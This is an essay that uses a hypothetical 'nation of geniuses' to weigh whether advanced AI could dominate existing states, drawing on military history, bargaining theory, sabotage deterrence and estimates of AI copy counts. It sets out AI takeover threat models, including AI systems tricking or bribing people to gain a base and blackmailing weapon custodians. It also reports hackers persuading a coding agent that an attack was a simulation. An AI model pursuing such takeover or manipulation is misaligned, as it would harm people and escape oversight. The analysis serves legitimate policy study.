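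Biddle starts from the fact that modern weapons can kill almost anyone who moves in the open. Armies survive by spreading out, hiding, and moving in small groups while other soldiers fire to stop the enemy from shooting back. Commanders hold troops in reserve and defend in depth, so that the enemy has to break through several lines. An army that does all this offers few targets, so the enemy gains little from better weapons. The same technological lead can be worth a great deal against an army that doesn't, because it suffers more with every improvement in the enemy's weapons.

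The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, says Biddle tested this on battles that seem to favor the other explanations. In March 1918 the Germans, with hardly any tanks, broke through British lines, partly because the British had crowded too many troops near the front. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen, France, with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had. The Germans had prepared a deep defense, and the British lost more than 300 tanks to advance about seven miles.

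These methods are hard to learn because junior officers have to make decisions on their own. Rulers who fear a coup often prevent this, and good weapons can't fully make up for the damage. Biddle and Long describe how such rulers rotate commanders often, promote them for loyalty and stop units from communicating with one another.

An army also needs mechanics, spare parts and practice to use its weapons well. Beckley reports that the engines of Soviet T-62 tanks wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept many weapons in storage and took them out only once or twice a year. That gave crews little chance to become good at using them.

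Geniuses would probably be very good at learning from a military campaign, provided they had an army and survived their first campaign. After beating Poland in 1939, German commanders studied their own army's mistakes and changed its organization before they attacked France. French tanks were at least as good as Germany's, but more of the German tanks had radios, and the Germans used their tanks in large groups.

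### The Gulf War of 1991

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. The coalition had about 795,000 troops and lost about 240 of them to enemy action. The most accurate prewar forecast of American losses was three times the actual number, and most forecasts were more than ten times too high.

The Dupuy Institute describes two groups of theorists who each thought the war had proved them right. One credited stealth aircraft, guided missiles and electronics, and the other the troops' training and dedication. The technology was impressive. American tanks could destroy Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72s from 3,700 meters away, while Iraqi shells fired from within 500 meters often failed to damage American tanks.

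In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) rejects both explanations. Bombing hadn't destroyed all of Iraq's best units, and many fought back. American Marines with tanks from the 1960s also had very low losses. But poor Iraqi training can't explain everything either, because mistakes only lead to deaths if the enemy can exploit them. Many Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed where the tanks were and couldn't stop a modern shell. American crews could see the tanks through smoke and blowing sand, and hit them before the Iraqis knew the Americans were there.

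Biddle's 1997 commentary attributes the Coalition's low losses to an interaction between skill and technology. Suppose, for illustration, that better weapons alone would have halved the losses, and so would better training alone. If the two worked independently, together they would have cut losses to a quarter. Biddle thinks losses fell much further because each made the other more useful. If he is right, the same Coalition would have lost many more soldiers against an army that knew how to dig in.

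One war can't show how often a technological lead wins, and countries drew different lessons from the Gulf War. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how Americans came to believe, after further wars in the 1990s, that they could achieve their goals largely from the air. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) reports that China's military mainly concluded that its services had to work together better, and paid less attention to skill.

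The Coalition won through accumulated technology and good organization, and there is no reason to think its people were born more capable than the Iraqis. A nation of geniuses could hope to gain both advantages, but it would need years to build the equipment and train with it.

### The conquistadors

In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force can conquer a huge one with a modest lead. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from opponents with more cannons than his.

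Kokotajlo doubts that weapons were enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of invading foreign countries. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. So even on this account, the conquerors' skill came from experience rather than greater natural ability.

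Historians give more weight to the local people who fought beside the Spanish. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, explains that the most important allies, the Tlaxcaltecs, had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They supplied tens of thousands of warriors, food and refuge. They expected the winners to collect tribute and leave local rulers alone, as victors in the region usually did, and didn't foresee that Spain would try to govern directly. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews a book that treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region.

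Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, still thinks technology decided the war. On open ground, Spanish horsemen in metal armor were nearly invincible. When Cortés marched back toward Tenochtitlan after the Aztecs had driven him out, he fought for several weeks before one of his Spaniards died. The Spanish were much more vulnerable in narrow places, and had lost 400 to 600 men when they fled the city along its causeways. Townsend argues that technology also kept Cortés's allies on his side, because they saw what Spanish weapons could do and knew that more ships could come. The Tlaxcaltecs made peace only after Cortés had burned more than ten of their villages.

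Townsend doesn't think better technology is a sign of greater intelligence. Europe and Asia had protein-rich crops such as wheat and peas much earlier than Mexico had a productive kind of corn, so Europeans and Asians settled down sooner and had more time to develop tools.

Disease helped the Spanish too. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed people on both sides, but few Spaniards. In Peru it had probably killed the previous emperor, which led to a civil war shortly before Pizarro arrived. Some of Kokotajlo's critics think a society that has lost so many people and leaders is no longer a fair test of a technological lead. He replies that Afonso had no help from disease. This is a good point, but Afonso was seizing ports, which a fleet can hold without controlling the country behind them.

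Looking only at the winners may also overstate how often a technological lead wins wars. Kokotajlo estimates that six to twelve other expeditions wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa's interior until the late 19th century, partly because of malaria.

Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. This is encouraging for a small nation of geniuses, because allies could supply the people it lacks. But Cortés found an empire full of people who hated its rulers and had never heard of Spain, whereas a modern government and its neighbors know what happened to the Aztecs.

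### Perry's ships in Japan

A technological lead sometimes wins without a battle. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy entered the bay below Edo (now Tokyo) with four warships, two of them steamships, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan had no navy that could fight them, and Edo depended on food that came by sea. Japan's rulers also knew that Britain had recently beaten China with steamships and modern guns. Perry returned with a larger fleet in 1854, and Japan agreed to a treaty that opened two ports.

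Lists of wars leave out Perry's success in Japan because nobody fought, so they may understate how useful technology is. But Perry asked for fairly little, mainly supplies, protection for shipwrecked sailors and the right to send a consul. Japan would probably have resisted a demand to give up its independence, and four ships couldn't have enforced one.

Perry's advantage came from American and European industry, and it didn't last. In 1860 a Japanese crew, with some American help, sailed a Dutch-built steamship across the Pacific. In 1905 Japan's navy destroyed most of a Russian fleet. The Japanese had needed machines, teachers and time to catch up, not greater intelligence.

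### Vietnam and Afghanistan

In Vietnam, the United States had far better technology and much more money than its opponents. It had more than 500,000 troops there at the peak in the late 1960s, and it dropped roughly twice as many tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia as all the Allies had dropped in the Second World War. American troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

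The Tet Offensive of 1968 shows that losing a battle can help a side win the war. The Vietcong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, attacked cities across the country, hoping to start an uprising. Biddle and Long note that the uprising never came and that the Vietcong suffered crippling losses. But the attacks convinced many Americans that the war was going badly, which helped the communists more than a military victory might have.

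The people who ran the American war in Vietnam were unusually able. Journalist David Halberstam called his book about them *The Best and the Brightest*. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had been president of Ford and was known for his skill with statistics. His department measured progress partly by counting dead enemies, which gave officers a reason to exaggerate and showed little about whether villagers supported the government. McNamara later wrote that he and his colleagues had been terribly wrong. A nation of geniuses might have noticed the mistake sooner. It might also have concluded that the war wasn't worth fighting, which would have saved many lives but wouldn't have brought South Vietnam under control.

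North Vietnam's main advantages were organization and a willingness to keep fighting despite enormous losses. It also received Soviet and Chinese weapons, including good air defenses, so the technological gap with the United States was smaller than one would expect from the two countries' economies.

The war in Afghanistan began much like the one in Mexico. In late 2001 a few hundred American special forces and intelligence officers, backed by air power and thousands of Afghan allies, drove the Taliban from power in about two months. The United States then spent 20 years trying to build a government that could survive without American support. It paid about $88 billion for Afghan security forces, which had around 300,000 members on paper, several times as many as the Taliban.

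The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last American troops had left, even though the Afghan army had more people and better equipment. The Afghan air force had depended on foreign contractors to maintain its aircraft, and most of them had gone home. Many soldiers had little food or ammunition and saw no reason to die for a government that seemed about to fall. Soldiers no longer expected their comrades to fight, and whole units surrendered or made deals.

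Biddle's *Military Power* leaves out guerrilla war, according to a review of the book, so it can't explain these defeats. The two wars are evidence that a country with enough of a lead to win conventional battles may still be unable to choose another country's government.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The bombs helped make Japan surrender, though Japan was already losing badly and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. Yet America couldn't dictate to the rest of the world. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, while communists won most of China.

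One reason is that America had few atomic bombs, with about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. They were stored unassembled, and a team of 39 people needed about two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. The Soviet Union was also enormous and had recently survived a German invasion.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the bombs would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but wouldn't by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. It also concluded that they wouldn't stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe. American leaders also had strong moral and political reasons not to attack a recent ally, and most voters wanted their soldiers home.

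The atomic bomb probably made Stalin more cautious. Soviet forces didn't shoot down the planes supplying West Berlin, for example, and Stalin ended the blockade after 11 months. But discouraging an attack is much easier than making another country change its government or give up territory.

American scientists learned from tests in 1948 how to make many more bombs from the same amount of material. Geniuses might have worked this out in 1945, but they would still have needed reactors, bombers and trained crews. They would also have had to hurry, because the Soviet Union was already copying the bomb. Beckley thinks such copying is harder today, because weapons depend on one another and on satellites, sensors and command centers. A leading country might therefore keep its lead for longer than the four years the United States had, though spies can steal software much more easily than a reactor.

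### Beating an army and ruling a country

Dominance can require destroying an army, occupying a country or getting its people to accept new terms, and the stronger side rarely managed all three.

| Case | Stronger side's main advantages | Beat the enemy's army? | Controlled the country? | Obtained consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–1521 | Technology, experience, allies' numbers | Yes | Gradually, through local rulers | From some groups |
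| Japan, 1853–1854 | Technology | No fighting | Didn't try | To a limited treaty, under threat |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Technology, training | Yes | Didn't try to control Iraq | Iraq accepted ceasefire terms |
| Vietnam, 1965–1973 | Technology, wealth | In most large battles | Partly | Not enough |
| Afghanistan, 2001–2021 | Technology, wealth, local allies | Yes, in 2001 | Partly | Not enough |
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–1949 | Technology | Didn't try | Didn't try | No |

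A cognitive advantage would help most with destroying an army. Better weapons, faster planning and quick learning all matter in battle, and the Gulf War suggests that they can strengthen one another. The results are also easy to see, so a side can notice and correct its mistakes.

Occupation depends much more on numbers. Under a common American planning rule, an occupier facing an insurgency needs at least 20 soldiers or police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants. Occupying an existing state of 350 million people would take 7 million, or about one in seven of the 50 million geniuses, counting children and the old. Drones might replace many of them, but people would still have to run courts, settle disputes and find out who had planted a bomb.

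An occupier needs far fewer troops when the population consents. After 1945 the United States occupied Japan with about 400,000 troops at the peak, fewer than six for every 1,000 Japanese, because the emperor had told his people to surrender and their own officials kept working. Cortés also relied on local rulers. Geniuses might be very good at judging which leaders to approach and what to offer them, but as foreigners they would still have to earn those leaders' trust.

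## What could the existing state do in response?

The existing state can act while the geniuses are still building factories, training an army and looking for allies. It can attack them, cut off their supplies, form a coalition, copy their inventions, lure away their people, rely on nuclear weapons or make a deal. Most of these responses work best while the geniuses are weak, which is also when the state has the least reason to think they are dangerous.

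### Why fight at all?

A deal should be possible in principle, because war destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treats war as a destructive gamble over something the two sides could have divided. Suppose the nation of geniuses would win a war with probability 0.7, and the winner takes the whole stake. Whoever wins, the nation loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake by fighting, and the state loses 0.2. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the nation and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the state, so both prefer any settlement that gives the nation between 0.6 and 0.9 of the stake.

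Such a range exists whenever war is costly, the two sides can divide the stake and neither enjoys gambling. Wars between rational states therefore need another explanation, and Fearon offers two.

One reason a deal can fail is that the sides disagree about who would win. If the state thinks the nation's chance of winning is only 0.3, it expects 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 from fighting, while the nation still wants at least 0.6. Together they want 1.1, but the whole stake is worth 1. With these costs, no deal is possible if the nation's estimate of its own chance exceeds the state's estimate of that chance by more than 0.3.

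The two sides can't settle the disagreement just by talking, because each has a reason to bluff and to hide its plans. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it meant to win. The geniuses would face the same difficulty with a new weapon, since demonstrating it would help the state prepare. The state could use satellites to count the geniuses' factories, but not to assess their ideas.

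The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks disagreement would be especially likely between people and AI systems because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, the two sides have never fought, and many people may assume that AI will always obey. The first two reasons also apply to human geniuses.

### A promise nobody can enforce

Fearon's other explanation is that one side can't be trusted to keep a deal once it becomes stronger. Suppose the nation's chance of winning is 0.3 today and will be 0.9 in ten years, with the same costs of war. Fighting today is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to the state. A permanent settlement that gave the nation between 0.2 and 0.5 would be better for both sides than fighting today.

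But in ten years the state would expect 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 from a war, which is worse than surrender. The nation could then break the settlement and demand everything, and no court could stop it. So the most the nation can credibly offer is to let the state have the whole stake for those ten years. If they make up a fifth of the future the state cares about, peace is worth 0.2 to the state and war now is worth 0.5, so the state attacks.

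In general, the state does better by attacking when

1 − p₁ − c > w + (1 − w)(1 − x₂)

Here p₁ is the nation's chance of winning now, c is the state's cost of war, w is the share of the future that comes before the shift in power, and x₂ is what the nation can demand afterward. That demand is its later chance of winning plus c, capped at 1. This is a rearrangement of Fearon's model, and the figures below are illustrative.

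| Nation's later chance of winning | What it can then demand | Best peace for the state | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The state can tolerate a small shift in power, but a large one leads it to attack, even though both sides agree on the odds of winning and neither is unusually greedy. As Fearon points out, the state fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing strength in this way, although Fearon thinks the worry made them more willing to risk war and probably didn't cause the war by itself.

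Powell (2006) also traces wars of this kind to large and rapid shifts in power. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call such shifts in economic strength exceedingly rare. If the geniuses' economy grew by 10% a year, they would need decades to catch up with a large state, which would leave time for many smaller bargains. If it doubled every year, the state would have only a few years to arm, find allies or reach an agreement.

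A rising country can make itself safer by giving up some of its new strength. The geniuses could, for example, admit inspectors or put their most important factories on the existing state's territory. For the AI version of the problem, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests reliable lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, and AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. All of these would reassure the state by making dominance harder, so a nation that wanted dominance would have a reason to refuse them.

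### Striking early

An early attack would be easiest against geniuses on bare land. Everything they need arrives by sea, they have one port and a few power stations, and they can't hit back. But the state would have to notice what they could become before they spread out, and persuade its own people that a country without an army is enough of a threat to justify a war.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that governments would attack over AI. They argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that a strike might not eliminate the rival's program, and that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they also think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it could see that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The geniuses would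 at first have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so they would depend much more than those countries on looking harmless.

The geniuses could respond in several ways. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND lists three approaches to preventing attacks on AI projects. A country can protect its facilities by hardening or hiding them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being open and sharing benefits. These approaches can conflict, because a country that hides its laboratories underground will find it hard to convince others that it is being open.

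The effects of a successful strike also may not last. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger secret program. Bombing would destroy the geniuses' equipment, but the survivors would still know how to build it and would have a much stronger reason to want weapons.

If attacking first brings a large enough advantage, peace can break down even without a long-term shift in power. Suppose the nation wins with probability 0.9 if it strikes first and 0.5 if the state does. With the costs used earlier, the nation needs a settlement of at least 0.8 to hold back, but the state would attack rather than concede more than 0.7. Fearon thinks such cases are rare, and that a first-strike advantage usually just leaves less room for a deal. A surprise attack on computer networks could provide a first-strike advantage.

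### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a modern form of early sabotage in detail. It argues that the major powers may soon deter one another from racing to superintelligence because each can sabotage the others' projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

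A government that feared a rival's project could begin by spying on it, then secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centers' computers or power supply, and finally bomb the buildings. Large data centers are hard to hide and take a long time to put underground, so a country racing for sole control would expect to lose its investment. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centers away from cities. They say they are describing a form of deterrence and aren't calling for attacks.

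This kind of deterrence works only if several conditions hold at once. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), each side needs red lines that it can monitor, and the ability and will to act when a rival crosses them. Security must also be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the AI, but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, doubts that a threat to attack a rival's AI projects is believable. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that neither is likely to have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the threat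 works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it. They also expect the threat to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms keep changing what a dangerous project needs.

These are serious objections to MAIM as a stable system, but a state could still carry out an occasional act of sabotage without one. It could delay the geniuses by damaging their only power station, perhaps without anyone proving who did it. To stop them for good, it would have to repeat the sabotage every time they rebuilt.

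### Cutting off supplies

A blockade would cause fewer deaths at first than bombing, and the state could lift it in return for concessions. For a blockade to work, the state must find out which imports the geniuses can't replace and stop other countries from supplying them. The geniuses could stockpile, smuggle, invent substitutes or offer a neutral country a high enough price to sell to them anyway.

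Chip export controls are the main current example. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and the Netherlands and Japan later limited sales of some chipmaking machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons, and recommends that governments track where the chips are and prevent smuggling. Chips suit this policy because very few companies can make the best ones.

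But the country that imposes export controls loses sales, and its companies complain. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, and a few months later it agreed to let them resume. The controls also give China more reason to build its own chip industry. In 2026 China was only months behind the US in AI, although it might have been closer without the controls.

In October 2026 China drafted its own export controls on AI technology. Knowledge is harder to withhold than chips, because a government can't withdraw a published paper, and very able people could learn a lot from what is already public. An embargo on machines would therefore damage a nation of geniuses far more than an embargo on knowledge would.

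Cutting off supplies can also provoke the war it is meant to avoid. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, cut it off. Japan decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor partly to keep the American fleet from interfering. Monteiro and Debs cite research suggesting that trade keeps the peace only while countries don't expect their partners to cut them off. Geniuses who saw an embargo coming would have a reason to seize a mine or a port while they still had fuel.

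### Coalitions, copies and defectors

The existing state could also form a coalition with other countries, which together have roughly eight billion people. If enough of them joined, the geniuses would face a much larger economy and have nowhere to buy machinery. But each government would rather sell to the geniuses and let someone else contain them. The state would have to form its coalition before these countries came to depend on the geniuses' medicines or software, and the geniuses would try to offer each country a separate deal.

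Napoleon's enemies struggled to unite against a single brilliant opponent. Prussia stayed out of the war of 1805 while he beat Austria and Russia, and he crushed Prussia in 1806 before Russian help arrived. In 1813 Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden finally fought together. They agreed to retreat when Napoleon was in command and attack his marshals instead, and they defeated him that October at Leipzig. An existing state could learn from their patience, but it couldn't copy their plan exactly, because a nation of geniuses would have marshals as good as Napoleon.

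A less able side can also reduce its opponent's cognitive advantage by being unpredictable. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose to an opponent who varied its choices. If a general tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes, even the cleverest enemy will guess right only half the time. This helps only when the routes are about equally good, and even then an enemy with enough drones can guard both.

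Weisiger also expects opponents to adapt. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and simple nets. To copy or counter an invention, the existing state has to see it in use, understand why it works and have factories that can produce the copy or countermeasure. The geniuses could save their best weapons for one decisive attack, but would then have little chance to test them in battle. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself harder to damage and learn to counter AI-enabled forces, whatever course the AGI race takes.

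Recruiting defectors could save the state much of the work of copying, because people bring know-how that documents leave out. Even if only one genius in 10,000 were willing to leave, that would be 5,000 people. Geniuses on bare land might be especially easy to tempt, since the state could offer them a house and a working laboratory. The state would first have to find out who was unhappy and what they knew.

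The geniuses could pay such people better, divide secrets among many teams or send false defectors with misleading plans. They could also close the border. East Germany lost about three million people to the West, many of them young and skilled, before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The wall kept most people in but damaged the government's reputation, and a nation that stopped its own citizens from leaving would probably find it harder to win over foreigners.

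### Nuclear deterrence

An existing state with nuclear weapons may not need to keep up with the geniuses. Writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that North Korea has only 2% of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, such a small country would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless it had a strong ally.

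Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of catastrophe. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. People usually care a great deal about defending their own government, but they may not risk their cities over a distant island.

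To escape this, the geniuses would have to destroy all the state's nuclear weapons or build a nearly perfect defense. Suppose they must destroy 100 weapons at once and have a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, they destroy all 100 only about 37% of the time. Even at 99.9% each, at least one weapon survives about one time in ten. The geniuses also couldn't rehearse the real attack, so they would have little reason to trust their own estimate of the chances.

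The state could make the geniuses' task harder by using decoys, hiding more submarines and keeping its command systems off the internet. If they built a perfect missile shield, the state could try to smuggle bombs in by land or sea. Fearon admits he has no answer to AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he thinks nuclear war might then be far from our biggest problem.

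*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion about AI. In an ordinary nuclear standoff, its model says that striking first pays only if the prize is worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. If π is 0.9 and I is negligible, a tenfold increase in D raises the necessary prize tenfold, so fear of retaliation discourages attack. In a race for human-level AI, the model assumes that the winner completely dominates everyone else and that nobody can retaliate. Waiting then makes a catastrophe no less likely, and even a terrible D gives neither side a reason to hold back.

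The two conclusions differ mainly because Fearon expects nuclear weapons to survive the arrival of powerful AI, while the model assumes they won't matter. Fearon has the better case for now because he gives practical reasons why a disarming attack is hard, whereas the model assumes total domination from the start. But a state that believed it was about to lose its nuclear weapons might use them first, even if the geniuses had no way of destroying them.

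Nuclear deterrence also has gaps. It doesn't stop an opponent from taking unimportant territory, bribing officials or gradually becoming much richer. The state would have to notice many small losses in time to resist, while the geniuses could keep each loss too small to seem worth a nuclear war. They could also build their own nuclear weapons, as France and China did within a decade. This would give them a good chance of survival, but the existing state would still have its weapons, so neither side could easily dictate to the other.

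### Would the geniuses rather trade?

The existing state might not need to contain the geniuses if they gained more from trading with it than from fighting it. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, makes this argument about AI systems that don't share our values. He expects many competing AI systems, none of which could easily overpower all the others. Even one that could take over would have to weigh conquest against working within the existing system of trade and law. War uses up resources and might fail, whereas an able newcomer can get very rich by selling things and owning property. Barnett adds that if people became too weak to threaten AI, it would also gain less from defeating them.

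Human geniuses would have even more reason than Barnett's AI systems to respect the law. They have families and savings, they want to travel, and they would trade with many countries that would notice if they robbed one. The United States could probably conquer Canada, but it gets most of what it wants from Canada through trade.

Barnett's critics reply that a strong enough newcomer may lose little in a war compared with what it stands to gain. Losing some factories might hardly matter to AI that could later use the resources of the whole solar system. Those with the power to take property have also often used it, regardless of the law. AI with a temporary lead might also attack before a rival caught up. Goldstein, who otherwise relies on Fearon's theory, agrees that it explains little when one side is vastly stronger. People don't negotiate with ants before building on an anthill, because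 the ants can't make building any harder.

As the earlier numbers show, the weaker side can get less from a settlement as it loses its ability to do harm. If the nation of geniuses would win a war with probability 0.99 and war would cost it only 0.01 of the stake, it will insist on at least 0.98. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but it leaves the state with at most 0.02. So Barnett could be right that the geniuses would never need to fight, but they could still achieve dominance because the state would accept almost any terms.

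Law gives limited protection in that position. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and won an important Supreme Court case in 1832. In 1838 the army still drove most of the remaining Cherokee from their land, and thousands died. The Cherokee had adopted the newcomers' institutions but could no longer threaten enough harm to deter removal.

Trade is safest for the existing state while the state can still do serious damage or withhold something the geniuses need. It would have to notice when the geniuses began making replacements for what it sells them. A good treaty signed early would help, but the state would be unwise to give up its nuclear weapons in exchange for one.

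## How well does a nation of geniuses stand for advanced AI?

A state could blockade a country of 50 million people, buy its medicines, or tempt its unhappy citizens to leave. Much of this makes less sense against AI, which has no ports and no desire to live abroad. Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, and the table lists the main differences.

| | Human geniuses | AI copies | Whom it favors |
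|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a member | About 20 years | Minutes, given spare chips | AI |
| Speed of thought | Normal | 10–100 times human speed, in Amodei's definition | AI |
| Passing on knowledge | Teaching and books | Copying files, or training the next model | AI |
| Upkeep | Food, homes, schools | Chips, electricity, cooling | AI |
| Bodies | Their own | Robots and willing people | People |
| Home | Land they hold | Computers that others own | People |
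| Mistakes | Vary from person to person | Often the same in many copies | People |
| Skills | Excellent in every field, by definition | Uneven | People |
| Motives | Human | Anything from obedient to alien | Either |
| Unity | 50 million opinions | One model, many users | Either |

### What copying changes

A nation of geniuses has to spend much of its labor on farming, nursing and teaching. AI copies need chips, power and repairs. Ordinary people now provide these for pay, so nearly every copy can work on research or weapons, but those people can also stop providing them.

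An AI's knowledge is harder to destroy than a human expert's. When an expert dies, a successor may need years of training. If a data center burns down, the AI copies running there stop, but anyone who has stored the model elsewhere can restart them on other chips.

Copying spreads mistakes too. Suppose ten reviewers check a battle plan, and each has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all ten miss it about one time in ten million. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, all ten miss it 20% of the time. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they work from different instructions and chance affects what each one writes.

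An enemy could exploit the similarity between copies of an AI, since a lie that fools one copy will probably fool many others. Different human generals may not all fall for the same lie. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in August hackers convinced a coding agent called Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation, and used it to attack seven companies.

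### How many copies could there be?

Karnofsky explains his estimate of several hundred million copies in the footnotes to Cold Takes. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, which is equivalent to running about 317 million copies for one year.

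The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took:

N = C/(r × T)

Here C is the number of calculations in training, r is the number per second that one copy needs, and T is the training time in seconds. If training took a year, the same chips could run 317 million copies at once. If it took three months on four times as many chips, those chips could run almost 1.3 billion.

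Both of Karnofsky's inputs are uncertain. He took them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and adjusted them for AI that arrives around 2036. He assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Changing only that assumption to the central estimate would cut the number of copies from 317 million to 32 million. He notes that using all the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his figure, because training would then need more computing power and happen later.

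An advanced AI chip does roughly 10^15 calculations per second and uses about a kilowatt, so it could run at most ten copies. Even 317 million copies would need about 32 million chips and 32 gigawatts, around 6% of average US electricity use. This is a rough illustration, but it shows why the number of running copies would be limited by how fast power stations could be built, even if the copying itself took only minutes.

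In 2021 a dollar bought about 10^17 calculations, so Karnofsky's training run would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 to 4 years, the run would cost between $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036, which few companies could afford. Running one copy for a year would cost only about $500 to $2,300, so a copy that earned even a modest salary could pay for several more. This supports Karnofsky's idea that AI systems could quickly finance their own growth.

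One critic who worked through the scenario in detail concludes that a government would probably fund the project. A government that feared its rivals would use the copies for drones, surveillance and weapons before ordinary science. Its rivals might attack the project before it was finished. The government might also put the computers in fortified sites with their own power supply and guards. Karnofsky's AI systems have to trick or bribe people to get a safe base, but in this version the government builds one for them.

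The critic also doubts that anyone could quickly find useful work for hundreds of millions of new workers. A trading firm that suddenly gained a million employees would have to decide what each should do, who should check it and how to keep them from getting in one another's way. New products would still need factories, trials and official approval, while the first developer might be only six months to two years ahead of its competitors. The copies could produce far more designs than anyone had time to build. The critic still thinks an AI takeover is plausible, but that it doesn't require so many copies.

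More recent figures suggest fewer but faster copies. Based on the size of data centers planned for about 2027, Amodei expects that the computers used to train powerful AI could run millions of copies of it. Three million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed would do 30 million to 300 million person-years of thinking a year, and the upper end is close to Karnofsky's total. Three million workers are easier to organize than 300 million, but fast workers spend a larger share of their time waiting for experiments and deliveries. The 100 million geniuses in Amodei's June essay seem to be an illustration, since the essay gives no calculation for them.

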